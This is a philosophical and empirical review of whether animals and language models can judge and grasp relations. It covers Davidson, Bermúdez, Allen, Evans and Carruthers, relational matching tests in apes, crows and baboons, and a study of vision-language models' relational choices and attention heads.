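Davidson brought in language because he thought a lone creature has no standard for being wrong. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, he argues that someone's reactions to two wolves are similar because someone else finds both the wolves and the reactions similar. Other people's reactions also help to determine what a thought is about. A wolf causes a pattern of light, which causes activity in the eye, which causes a cry, and the cry might be about any of these causes. If another person also reacts to the wolf, and the two people react to each other, the wolf stands out as the cause they share. Davidson called this triangulation.

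Roskies objects that creatures could triangulate by acting together, without speaking. She also thinks the account assumes what it should explain, because someone who uses another person's reactions to learn about an external world must already take that person to be part of it.

Against her first point, Davidson could say that mutual adjustment isn't enough for an idea of error. Couto (2022) discusses young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call and which adults seem to correct. The young monkeys get better at calling, but that doesn't show whether any monkey recognizes a call as a mistake. Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, because neither teaches the concept of doing something incorrectly.

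This is a good point against treating every correction as a lesson about error, but it also applies to spoken corrections. When a parent first says "no, that's a cow", the words are just another sound that affects what the child does next. If the child later learns that they mean he or she was wrong, something other than the correction itself must explain how. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, raises a related problem for philosophers who think that concepts depend on shared norms and therefore on language. He argues that if a learner needs language to acquire any concept, no one could acquire a first one.

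Couto suggests a more cautious reading of Davidson, in which Davidson never denied that animals think and held only that we could never confirm it. Some passages fit this reading. *Thought and Talk* presents part of its case as a proposal that we need not accept. But in *Rational Animals* Davidson states that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", which is hard to read as a claim only about evidence.

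Davidson's argument doesn't show that judging requires a concept of judgment, but his coin example describes well what someone with that concept can do. When they replace one judgment with another, they can also remember the earlier one and recognize it as false.

### Do thoughts about thoughts need sentences?

José Luis Bermúdez accepts that animals think, and he argues that language is necessary only for thinking about thoughts. Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), calls this intentional ascent, and he calls thinking about words and sentences semantic ascent. His claim is that the first requires the second. The argument goes as follows:

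1. To ask whether a thought is true, or what follows from it, the thinker must hold the thought in mind.
2. The thinker must hold it in a form that reveals its structure, because what follows from a thought depends on how its parts fit together.
3. Mental images and maps don't reveal this structure. An inner code like Fodor's might have it, but no one is aware of the sentences of such a code.
4. Sentences of a public language reveal the structure, and we can be aware of them when we say them or imagine saying them.
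5. So only creatures with a public language can think about thoughts.

If this is right, a chimpanzee could judge that a box is empty but never think that this judgment was mistaken. Bermúdez thinks that attributing thoughts to others also requires language. Butterfill, in a review of *Thinking without Words*, explains that the argument also covers negation, because for Bermúdez a thought that contains "not" requires thinking about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another. An animal could not then judge even that the bread is not the meat, Kant's example of telling things apart logically.

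This last part seems too strong. A truth table shows how "not" affects the truth of a sentence, but someone who thinks that the bread is not the meat is thinking about bread and meat, not about the truth of anything. Nelson also objects that experiments on how adult humans reason conflict with Bermúdez's view that inference depends on the form of thoughts. Bermúdez does allow animals simpler substitutes for many of the abilities he ties to language. For example, an antelope could represent a lion as absent from the waterhole without thinking it false that the lion is there.

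Lurz's *In Defense of Wordless Thoughts about Thoughts* argues that Bermúdez seems to confuse either a thought with the thing that carries it, or that carrier with whatever we use to hold the thought in mind. If I think about your belief that the shop is shut, I need some way to represent your belief, but my representation need not have the same form as whatever carries the belief in your head, just as a map of a mountain need not be steep. I might use one mental map of where things are and another of where you think they are. These maps may not show all the structure of your thought, but they could be enough for me to notice that you are wrong about the shop.

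People also seem to notice their own mistakes without putting the mistaken thought into words. Someone halfway to work may think "the oven!" and realize that they were wrong to think they had turned it off. *Bermúdez's View on Inner Speech*, a critique of the theory, calls the proposed role for inner speech psychologically unrealistic. It also argues that if words have to reveal the structure of a thought, inner speech is either superfluous or inaccurately described. A possible reason is that someone who grasps the structure well enough to choose the right words may not need them, while fragments like "the oven!" don't reveal the structure at all.

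The objections weaken the claim that thinking about one's own judgments requires sentences. But it is still plausible that writing or saying a judgment makes it much easier to examine. For example, it is hard to check every step of a long calculation without writing it down.

### Detecting one's own mistakes

The philosopher Colin Allen proposed a test for concepts that doesn't mention language. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he held that we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of some kind of thing X if it meets three conditions:

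1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some things that are not Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own discrimination errors between Xs and other things.
3. It can learn to discriminate better because it can detect those errors.

Suppose a dog that has learned to fetch ducks picks up a wooden decoy, drops it, and from then on sniffs floating shapes before picking them up. The dog first treated the decoy as a duck and then as something else, even though the decoy looked the same. This suggests that the dog has some standard for ducks apart from how they look, which it wouldn't have if it were simply responding to a certain outline.

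The dog doesn't seem to need a concept of error to do this. It may represent the decoy first as a duck and then as not a duck, and tend to change its habits after such conflicts. Even the controller that learns to discount its temperature sensor detects an error and improves as a result, without any concept of judgment. A defender of Allen could restrict the test to animals, or require them to detect errors in more flexible ways. Either way, his conditions are meant to show that an animal has a concept of ducks, and it can meet them without having a concept of error.

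We could also apply Allen's test to false judgments, though he didn't propose this. The animal would have to discriminate some of its own false judgments from its true ones, for example by declining trials on which it is about to answer wrongly. It would also have to detect when it had made that discrimination badly, by doubting a correct answer or trusting a wrong one, and learn from this when to trust its answers. This is much harder than declining difficult trials. Even so, an animal might pass by learning which pictures or sounds it tends to get wrong, so the experiment would have to rule that out.

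### Simple thoughts and general concepts

Hans-Johann Glock defends a position between Davidson's and the view that animal thoughts differ from ours only in degree. In *Animal Minds*, he argues mainly against the claim that thought requires language, which he calls "lingualism". According to Couto, Glock thinks Davidson's arguments support a modified middle position, on which animals have thoughts of a simpler kind than ours.

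On this middle position, a creature can have only thoughts that its behavior could express. A dog's barking up the oak can express the thought that the cat is up there. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that a dog may be afraid that its master will beat it, but not that its master will beat it tomorrow. It is hard to imagine what a dog could do today to express a fear about tomorrow in particular.

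Glock rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires a concept of belief. In *Can Animals Judge?* (2010), he also questions the assumption that a thinker must have every concept we use to report its thought. We may then say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak without supposing that it knows what an oak is. This middle position therefore allows animals to judge simple things without a concept of judgment. Its weakness is that it relies on our sense of what a behavior expresses. A dog that leaves the oak and searches the maple expresses a new thought about the cat. Glock's approach suggests that the dog doesn't also express the thought that it was wrong, because the new thought is enough to explain what it does.

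Evans's *generality constraint* gives a more exact way to ask which concepts a thinker has. *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) states that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for anything *b* they can think about. Evans didn't mean that this requires words in the thinker's head. If a dog really thinks that the cat is up the oak, it has one ability to think about the cat and another to think of something as being up the oak, and it can use each without the other.

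Evans thought that the constraint distinguishes thought from the processing of information in our brains. Suppose a monkey compares two patches of dots and tends to skip the trials it would get wrong. If it does this because it can think "my judgment is false", it should also be able to apply the idea of a false judgment to another monkey's choice, its own choice between two sounds, and the choice it made yesterday. An internal signal of doubt that only affects skipping on the dot task would not meet the constraint.

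Peter Carruthers thinks that Evans asked for too much. He argues that honeybees have concepts because they combine some of their representations, for example when they use information about a direction and a distance to find different goals, even though they can't combine everything they represent. It seems reasonable to allow concepts that combine with only some others. But a concept of judgment could not be very limited in this way, since someone who could think only about their own judgments of dots would not be thinking about judgments as such. In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson concludes from their success at matching pairs by relation that crows and amazon parrots have the concepts of same and different, but these are not concepts of judging.

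### Reading one's own mind

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argues that people have to work out what they themselves think, though most would say they don't. On his view, they find out about their own judgments using the same capacity they use to work out what others think. They have more to go on in their own case, including what they feel, what they picture and what they silently say to themselves. But they can't observe the judgment itself, and they don't notice that they are interpreting.

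Carruthers relies on cases in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own minds. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Michael Gazzaniga studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When Gazzaniga showed the instruction "walk" to the right hemisphere, the patient got up and explained that he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the instruction.

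The stockings experiment shows that people can be wrong about *why* they judged as they did, but not that they were wrong about *what* they judged or had to infer it. The patient's case comes closer, since he claimed an intention he probably never had, but people with intact brains might usually have direct access to their judgments and guess only when that access fails. Carruthers replies that his theory predicts false reports where the person's evidence is misleading, while anyone who adds direct access has to explain why it fails in just those cases. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't settle how often people interpret themselves in ordinary life.

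If Carruthers is right, a creature that couldn't understand others as making judgments couldn't think about its own judgments either. Gopnik and Astington's experiment fits this, since the children who forgot their own false belief about the candy box also tended to have trouble predicting what another child would think was in it. Carruthers explains in first-order terms why some animals decline difficult trials, so he doesn't take this behavior as a sign that they have a concept of their own judgments.

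### Systems that have language

Animals seem to make judgments but have no sentences in which to say that they were wrong. A language model can easily produce such sentences, but it is less clear that it judges anything. Most of the arguments above concern people and animals, so applying them to language models requires some inference.

Davidson himself did not rule out rational machines. In *Rational Animals* he left open whether their origin is the only thing that keeps computers from being rational. His later essay *Turing's Test* (1990) is about the test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that typed answers alone can't show whether a machine means anything by its words, because the interrogator can't see how the words are connected to the things they seem to be about.

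Murray Shanahan argued similarly about language models in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022). He held that a bare model, which only predicts likely words, doesn't make judgments, because having beliefs about the world involves being able to update them in light of evidence from it. He noted that connecting a model to other systems, such as a robot with a camera, makes the question harder. Many models now search the web, run programs and react to the results, so his reason for denying that bare models make judgments doesn't automatically apply to them.

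For Davidson, having language includes being able to interpret what others say and think, so he would not accept that a system could have language in this full sense without making judgments. On his view, a model either takes part in conversations about a shared world, in which case it judges and has a concept of judgment, or it produces strings of words that only its users understand. Glock's position is less strict. A model's behavior consists largely of text, which could express almost any thought, including the thought that its last answer was wrong. But we can tell what a dog thinks from its barking partly because the barking fits with what the dog wants and does next, and it is unclear how much of a model's text fits with comparable wants and actions.

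On Bermúdez's view, a language model has the sentences that animals lack. In its chain of thought, it can write "the bread is stale" and then assess that sentence. If he is right that a thought can be examined only when it is put into a sentence, a model that can't write out its reasoning should be much worse at assessing its own judgments. But he argued only that sentences are necessary for this kind of assessment. A model could assess "the bread is stale" the same way whether it or a user had written the sentence, without treating it as its own judgment.

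Under Allen's conditions, it matters whether the model itself detects the error. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual text and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The model improves, but it need not represent the error, which the algorithm computes. A better test would be whether a trained model can detect its mistakes during a conversation and make fewer of them later in the same conversation.

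The generality constraint is also easy for a model to meet in words. It can write that its own judgment was false, that yours was, and that Napoleon's was. But it was trained on many such sentences, so writing them is little evidence that it uses one general ability to produce them all. To find out, we would have to test whether it uses the same internal states to assess its own answers and other people's, on different subjects.

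Carruthers's theory separates the question of whether a model has privileged access to its own judgments from the question of whether it has a concept of judgment. A model might form its view of its own answer by reading the answer, exactly as it would read a stranger's. It would then have no privileged access to its own judgment, but it could still be using a real concept of judgment, as people do when they think about others. A model's report could also depend on an internal signal that no outside observer can see, without involving any idea of what it is for a judgment to be false.

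| Position | What a concept of judgment requires | Animals | Language models (mostly inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The idea of objective truth, which comes from talking with others about a shared world | They make no judgments | Text alone doesn't show that they mean anything |
| Bermúdez | Public-language sentences to hold judgments in view | They can think, but not about thoughts | They have the sentences, but may not have the thoughts |
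| Allen, extended to judgments | Telling some false judgments from true ones, noticing mistakes in this, and improving | Possible in principle | Possible, if the model and not just its training detects the mistakes |
| Glock | Behavior that could express the thought that a judgment was false | They can make simple judgments, but probably lack the concept | Their text could express the thought, but it is unclear whether it does |
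| Evans | Being able to think of any judgment, one's own or another's, as false | A signal tied to one task is not enough | Their sentences combine freely, but their internal states need testing |
| Carruthers | The ability to understand others as judging, applied to oneself | Declining difficult trials doesn't show it | They could have the concept without privileged access |

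## Tests of whether animals and models match things by relation

Reimarus thought that no creature could grasp a resemblance without a word or other sign for it. Psychologists have since tested whether animals can respond to sameness and difference regardless of which things are being compared.

In *same-different training*, an animal sees two pictures and gets food for one response if they are alike and for another if they are not. A pigeon might have to peck a left key for two identical leaves and a right key for a leaf and a shoe. The experimenter then tests it with new pictures. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008), a review arguing for a fundamental difference between human and animal minds, reports that parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all succeeded at this with only two items on display.

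*Relational matching-to-sample* is more demanding, because the animal has to match the relation between two items. Suppose the sample is a pair AA, such as two apples, and the choices are BB, two shoes, and CD, a key and a spoon. The correct choice is BB, because the shoes are the same as each other, just as the apples are. If the sample were EF, a cup and a glove, the correct choice would be CD, because the items in each pair are different. Neither choice contains anything from the sample, so looking for a familiar item doesn't help.

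Ordinary matching, in which the animal picks the item identical to the sample, is much easier to pass without any idea of sameness. If the only pictures are a circle and a line, there are four ways to arrange the sample and the two choices. As *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* explains, an animal could memorize which side is rewarded in each arrangement. Experimenters therefore test with new items. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes pigeons that learned to match red and green and then had some success with blue and yellow, but perhaps only because the new colors looked enough like the old ones. Pigeons that learned with shapes and then matched colors are better evidence of a general rule. Pigeons are also wary of anything unfamiliar, so their accuracy may drop with new items even if they have learned the rule.

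### Chimpanzees with and without symbols

The psychologist David Premack taught chimpanzees to use pieces of plastic as words. The chimpanzees learned to place the piece for "same" between two oranges and the piece for "different" between a banana and an apple, and most could then do this with new objects. When he gave these chimpanzees the relational matching task, they succeeded on their first problem. Chimpanzees without such training never matched relations on their own. Some learned to by trial and error on a few same and different pairs, but they often needed hundreds of attempts. Children begin to match relations at about four or five.

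Untrained chimpanzees notice whether two objects are the same or different. Premack gave four 18-month-old chimpanzees a pair of toys to play with, then a new pair, and measured how long they played with the new pair. The method is a variant of the looking-time tests used with infants, and relies on young animals losing interest in what they have got used to. After playing with two identical toys (AA), the chimpanzees played longer with two different ones (CD) than with another identical pair (BB). After playing with two different toys, they played longer with an identical pair. They seem to have got used to whether the toys matched, as well as to their colors and shapes.

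Premack's explanation for why the same animals fail at matching is that it requires them to compare relations. To lose interest in alike toys, a chimpanzee only has to respond to how the two toys in front of it are related. To match, it has to compare the relation in the sample with the relation in each of the choices. He suggested that one can check whether two apples are alike by mentally laying one over the other, but two apples don't fit over two shoes any better than over a key and a spoon. A chimpanzee that has a symbol for "same" can get around this by labeling both the apples and the shoes "same", then matching the labels as it would match identical objects.

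This is a plausible account of how symbols help, but untrained chimpanzees may also fail because they don't know what the task requires. A chimpanzee doesn't need to be taught what to do with a toy, but in the matching task it has to work out that the sample matters, and that it should match the relation rather than the color or size. An animal could represent the relation and still not work this out. The chimpanzees that learned after hundreds of trials may have been slow to discover which choices were rewarded.

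Later results also weaken the link to language. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that chimpanzees with no language training did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee who had been through both language training and tests of analogy. The researchers attributed the success of Premack's animals to experience with tokens that always went with a particular relation, and concluded that language was not needed. Tokens may not be needed either, since Penn and colleagues cite a study by Jennifer Vonk (2003) in which three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training passed a version of the test that used pairs.

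### Two crows in Moscow

*Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known result in non-primates, from two hooded crows. On each trial, an experimenter slid a tray into the cage with a sample card in the middle and a cup on either side. A choice card covered each cup, and the crow chose by uncovering one, which might contain mealworms.

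The crows first learned ordinary matching by color, by shape and by the number of items on a card. They could then match by size without having trained on it. In the main experiment, every card showed a pair of items. Each session had 36 identity trials, where one choice repeated the relevant features of the sample, and 12 relational trials, where the correct pair matched the sample only in whether its two items were the same or different. Only the correct cup contained worms on identity trials, but both cups did on relational trials, so that the rewards wouldn't teach the birds to match by relation. There were eight sessions each for size, shape and color.

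The crows did well from the start. In the first session with size, one got 9 of the 12 relational trials right and the other got 11. Across the first sessions for all three features, they got 27 and 29 of the 36 relational trials right. A guessing bird would get 27 or more right about once in 500 tries. Over all eight sessions, they averaged about 69% and 75% on relational trials, and both averaged about 75% on identity trials.

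Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, list faults in the method. A crow might have switched quickly from one cup to the other, nobody checked the scoring against a second observer's, and the crows might have heard or smelled the worms. The last objection is weak for the relational trials, because there were worms on both sides. The possible scoring errors are more concerning, though it is hard to see why they would favor the relational match.

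More seriously, the rewarded identity trials before the test could also have taught the crows to match by relation, since the correct pair on those trials shared the sample's relation as well as its items. Their success would still be real, but less spontaneous. Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues themselves suggest in *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?* (2021) that success may depend critically on the kind of identity matching an animal has done before. By 2021, amazon parrots had also passed similar tests.

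The crows had also learned to match cards by number. A crow that still matched by number, but counted kinds of things instead of items, would choose correctly every time. Two apples are one kind, as are two shoes, while a key and a spoon are two. According to Dymond and Stewart, Vonk proposed a similar rule, in which the bird sees each card as a single pattern with one or two colors and picks the card with the same number of colors.

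### Matching the amount of variety

The idea that animals respond to how varied a display is, and not to a relation within it, had come up earlier in work on pigeons and baboons. Researchers measured variety with *entropy*, a quantity from information theory:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of icons in the display that are of kind $i$. If all 16 icons are identical, their kind has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If all 16 are different, each has a share of 1/16. Since $\log_2(1/16)$ is −4, each icon contributes 4/16 of a bit, and the total is 4 bits. A display with eight copies of one icon and eight other icons that each appear once has an entropy of 2.5 bits. For pairs, the entropy is 0 bits if the two items are the same and 1 bit if they differ.

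An animal sensitive to this quantity could solve the relational task by choosing the display whose variety is closest to the sample's. If the sample is AA, the animal would choose BB over CD, because AA and BB both have 0 bits and CD has 1. The animal has to register somehow that icons repeat, but it doesn't have to think of anything as the same as anything else. In this respect it resembles van den Berg's dog, which responds to how many impressions two people share without noticing that they share any.

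In *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001) trained six baboons to give one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different ones. The baboons also did this with new icons. When they were shown mixtures, in which some icons repeated and others didn't, their responses varied with the amount of variety, and entropy described the responses better than several other measures did. If the baboons had been judging whether all the icons were the same, they should have given the "different" response to every mixture. Tests with jittered and blurred icons suggested that they weren't relying on how orderly the display looked.

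*Discriminating the relation between relations* (Fagot, Wasserman and Young, 2001) describes experiments in which two baboons learned to match displays of 16 pictures by whether the pictures were all alike or all different. The baboons transferred this to samples made of new pictures. Two people did the same task. When the sample shrank from 16 pictures to 2, the people were hardly affected. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but dropped to chance when they were different.

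Entropy explains why only one kind of trial became harder. Two identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, just like 16 identical pictures. Two different pictures have an entropy of 1 bit, far from the 4 bits of the varied displays the baboons were used to. But if the choice displays still had 16 pictures, 1 bit is closer to 0 than to 4, so a baboon that picked the closer amount should have been wrong nearly every time rather than half the time. The account therefore needs an extra assumption, such as a learned cut-off at around 1 bit. This cut-off would also fit another result that Penn and colleagues report, that baboons can manage with samples of three or four items, since three different items have an entropy of 1.6 bits, though choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes it a weak prediction.

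#### The argument from variety

Penn and colleagues use these findings to argue more generally that an animal can pass a relational matching test in two simple steps. It roughly estimates how much the items in each display vary, then follows a rule such as "if the sample varies little, choose the display that varies little". The rule uses only these estimates, not the items or how they relate to each other, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the animal understands sameness as a relation.

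There is also evidence that animals take shortcuts in these tests. Pigeons and baboons find same-different tasks much easier with 16 items than with 2, which would be odd if they were checking whether all the items were the same, because two items are quicker to check. People are also sensitive to variety, but most distinguish sharply between displays with no variety and displays with any. Sarah, an ape, had apparently solved analogies between shapes, in which, for example, a big blue triangle goes with a little one just as a big yellow crescent goes with a little one. Oden, Thompson and Premack (2001) retested her with more careful materials and found that she was tracking how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of color and shape the same as a change of size and fill, since both were two changes.

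The argument shows convincingly that the matching task alone can't establish a concept of sameness, but it is less convincing as an account of how every successful animal solves the task. Pigeons and baboons did better with large displays in those experiments, while the crows and some of the apes succeeded with pairs. Baboons have since worked with pairs too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes an experiment in which Fagot and Thompson gave 29 baboons a relational task that began with only two shapes, and it presents the outcome as proof that animals can perceive analogies without language. Success with pairs makes it less likely that an animal needs a lot of variety to notice any. The animal could still be matching displays by their amount of variety, however, because a pair of identical items has 0 bits of variety and a pair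 of different items has 1 bit.

#### Is a sense of variety a rival to a concept?

Some of the researchers who discovered the role of entropy didn't see it as a reason to deny animals concepts. Fagot and colleagues concluded that baboons can discriminate relations between relations, possibly by detecting entropy, and that people may use additional processes. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008), in *Concept Learning in Animals*, hold that animals show several of the major kinds of concept that others have claimed for humans alone. These researchers think sensitivity to variety may be how animals tell sameness from difference, whereas Penn and colleagues think animals respond to variety instead of judging whether things are the same or different.

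Part of this disagreement is about the word "concept". If responding correctly to new cases is enough for having a concept of sameness, the baboons and crows have one, and entropy is a theory of how it works. This report uses "concept" to mean an element of thought that combines freely with others. The mechanism matters under that definition, because a measure of entropy used only to choose between displays may not combine with other elements of thought.

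Nelson defends the stronger claim that the crows and parrots must have been aware of an abstract relation. He starts from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who thought of animal representations as maps. A map can show that a town is large by putting its name in bold, and that it is north of another by placing its name higher up. Nelson grants that a bird could match by size in this way, by representing each large shape with a "bold" sign and looking for the bold one.

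Nelson thinks that a map an animal uses to get around can't also show sameness. If the map put the signs for two things close together to show that they are the same shape, the distance between signs could no longer show how far apart the things are, which the animal needs to know. He conjectures that any other way of showing sameness on the map would also displace something the animal needs. He takes a further reason from Gottlob Frege's remarks on number. If someone hands you a deck of cards and asks "how many?", you need to know whether they mean cards, suits or packs. Likewise, you can't say whether two things are the same until you know in what respect. Nelson concludes that representing sameness means representing something about the features of things, and only indirectly about the things themselves, and that only a creature with concepts can do this.

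In his example trial, the sample card shows a blue cross and a green square. One choice is a yellow triangle with a red circle, and the other is a yellow triangle with a red triangle. All three cards have two colors, so color doesn't help the bird choose. It has to pick the first card because that card's shapes differ, like the sample's. If we measure entropy by treating each colored shape as one item, all three cards have 1 bit, so the simplest version of the variety account fails here.

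A bird could instead choose correctly by tracking the total variety in color and shape, without separating the two, much as Sarah seems to have tracked the number of changes. The sample has a total of 2 bits, the correct card has 2 and the wrong card has 1. An experimenter could prevent this strategy from working by using a sample with two shapes in one color and offering a choice between a card with two shapes in one color and a card with one shape in two colors, since both cards would have the same total. Vonk proposed a similar control.

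Even a bird that passed this control might not be aware of a relation. Nelson's conjecture assumes that the map has no spare features, but the map could underline every card that has only one kind of shape on it. This is a fact about the individual card, and it seems no harder to put on a map than the fact that a town is large. The bird could then follow the rule "if the sample is underlined, choose the underlined card". Nelson could rightly answer that something in the bird must compare the shapes before it can underline the card, but the process that compares them can pass on only the result. His argument makes it reasonable to think that the crows represent something more abstract than color or shape, but it doesn't show that they represent a relation.

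### Models that choose between two kinds of match

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, adapted the task for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model gets two sample pictures, both labelled with the same made-up word, such as "XXX", and has to pick which of two further pictures is also an XXX. In one trial, each sample shows a row of three shapes in the order small, large, small. One choice has the same order of sizes but consists of green squares, which were in neither sample. The other reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern.

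The animal task has a correct answer, and nothing from the sample reappears in the choices. In the model task, both answers are defensible, because someone who hears "XXX" for two pictures containing certain shapes could reasonably apply it to a third picture with the same shapes. Minegishi and colleagues therefore treat the results as a measure of the model's preference, not its accuracy. Studies of people show a similar shift in preference, from objects toward relations, as children grow up.

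The standard set had 729 trials, which covered 25 combinations of color and size patterns. Each model saw every trial twice, with the choices in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%. When the models had to answer at once, their relational choices ranged from 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 100% for the larger GPT-5.4. The researchers then asked them to write out their reasoning first. This made a great difference to some models and none to others:

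| Model | Relational choices, answer only | Relational choices, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |

A model with a low score in this table may still be able to detect the relation. Given the same pictures, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose the familiar objects when it answered at once but almost never did after reasoning. The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, scored 50% both times, which suggests that it had no preference for either kind of match.

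Like the baboons, several models that tended to match by object made relational choices more often when each picture contained more objects. GPT-5.4-mini made relational choices about 23% of the time with three objects and about 67% with 20. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a pattern stands out more when more objects share it, which might also be why animals do better with 16 icons than with 2.

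Matching by amount of variety is less likely to explain the models' relational choices than the animals'. A row of small, large, small has the same entropy as a row of small, small, large, 0.92 bits, so variety can't distinguish patterns that differ only in order. The models could also have used shape as a shortcut, because the relational match always used a single shape throughout, like the samples, while the object match mixed shapes. Removing this difference changed the scores of the six models tested by less than two percentage points.

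#### Matching by number

Because several models scored 100% on the standard trials, Minegishi and colleagues made a harder version in which the samples share only their number of objects. The samples might show three red squares and three blue triangles, and the model then chooses between three green circles and five red squares. The three strongest models had all scored 100% before. On the harder version, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match in 99% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93% and GPT-5.4 in 82.5%. Among the open models, whose weights anyone can download, larger ones again did much better than smaller ones. InternVL3, for example, scored 26% with 8 billion parameters and 98% with 38 billion.

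This is a useful check on the perfect scores, which may partly reflect how simple the standard pictures were. A model with a fully general preference for relations over objects should keep it when the relation changes from pattern to number. But counting objects in an image may itself be hard for a model, and a counting mistake would produce the same results as a preference for familiar objects.

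#### Two routes inside the model

The researchers also compared the open models' activations for the four pictures at every layer to measure which pictures the models represented as similar. In early layers, the sample pictures were closest to the choice with the same objects. In models that preferred relations, the samples became closest to the choice with the same pattern in later layers. This change happened a little under halfway through the layers in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, about a third of the way through in one with 9 billion, and not at all in the smallest Qwen model.

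To find out whether this affected the answers, Minegishi and colleagues altered individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the input to another. They ran Gemma-4-26B on a trial where the relational match was picture A, and replaced one head's activity with its activity from a run where the relational match was picture B. Most heads made almost no difference. One head near the end of the model supported the relational answer most strongly, and one in the middle supported the object answer. They conclude that two circuits compete, one for objects and one for relations, and that the model's immediate answer depends on which is stronger.

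Zeroing the three strongest relational heads reduced the model's relational choices from 100% to 50% when it answered at once. This is good evidence that the model needs those heads for its immediate answers, but it is less clear what they do. The strongest is in one of the last layers, so it might be passing on a choice already made in earlier layers. The heads also seem to matter beyond this task. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from colored grids, removing them reduced accuracy more than removing three other heads at random.

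When the same damaged model could write out its reasoning, it again chose the relational match 100% of the time, so it could reach the answer through words without relying on those heads. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 describes the samples as rows of identical shapes and looks for a choice that fits the description. Premack suggested a very similar method for his chimpanzees, who could label each pair and then compare the labels. Correct answers with and without written reasoning may therefore be evidence about different abilities in the same model.

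### What passing shows about concepts

An animal with a concept of sameness should be able to use it outside the task in which it learned to respond to sameness. The least encouraging evidence on this comes from a baboon experiment by Bovet and Vauclair (2001), which Penn and colleagues discuss. The baboons had learned to tell pairs of identical objects from pairs of different ones, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as the same if both were food or if neither was. They needed an average of 14,576 further trials before they were right 80% of the time with new pairs. It is hard to see why this took so long if they had a concept of sameness that they could combine with their grasp of what is food.

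Dymond and Stewart describe an experiment by Sidman and colleagues (1982) in which monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children learned to choose red when they saw a horizontal line and green when they saw a vertical one. When the experimenters then showed them a color and let them choose a line, the children chose the line that went with the color, but the monkeys and baboons didn't. One sea lion later did better on a related test, which others have not repeated. The lines and colors went together only because the experimenters paired them, whereas two apples actually look alike. The monkeys' and baboons' failures are therefore evidence against a very general idea of equivalence in these animals, but they could still have a narrower grasp of visual sameness.

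The crows have the better claim to grasping relations. They applied what they had learned with colors, shapes and numbers to size, and they extended what they had learned about matching single items to matching pairs, so they had learned more than a habit tied to certain pictures. It is still unclear whether they matched a relation, a number of kinds or an amount of variety, but all three are fairly abstract, and the crows had no symbols for them. If they matched the relation, Reimarus was wrong to think that grasping a relation requires a public sign, though he could still say that the crows had a private sign. The strongest models can match numbers, handle order patterns and work through words, so it is reasonable to credit them with a general ability to match by relation.

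This evidence bears on whether animals judge at all. A crow that represents the key and the spoon as different is partly capable of what Kant calls logical differentiation, which is recognizing that one thing is not another. Registering only that the card is varied doesn't require any of that capacity.

The evidence bears much less on whether they have a concept of judging. The relations in these tests are between objects, such as two apples or two shoes, so grasping what researchers often call "relations between relations" doesn't require thinking about thought. A person could notice that two apples are alike in the way that two shoes are, and complete the whole test, without considering that they might be wrong. Nelson concludes that the crows have second-order representations, by which he means representations that group or operate on other representations. He explicitly doesn't mean that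 the crows know they are representing anything.

Nelson argues that some animals can distinguish how things are from how they look, which is closer to an understanding of error. Krachun and colleagues (2016) let chimpanzees choose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. The chimpanzees had already seen what the lenses did. All of them got the larger grape, even when the experimenters had moved the containers out of sight so that the chimpanzees couldn't just follow it. Nelson takes this as evidence that chimpanzees implicitly grasp the difference between appearance and reality.

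The chimpanzees had clearly learned not to go by apparent size. But they could do this by representing the grape behind a certain lens as larger than it looks, which is a thought about a grape. To think that they would have been wrong to trust their eyes, they would also need to represent a judgment of their own, and choosing a grape doesn't require this. Matching tasks don't require it either, because the animal responds only to the cards. To test whether an animal can assess its own answers, an experimenter has to give it a way to act on that assessment, such as the option to decline a trial it would probably get wrong.

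## Tests of whether animals monitor their own uncertainty

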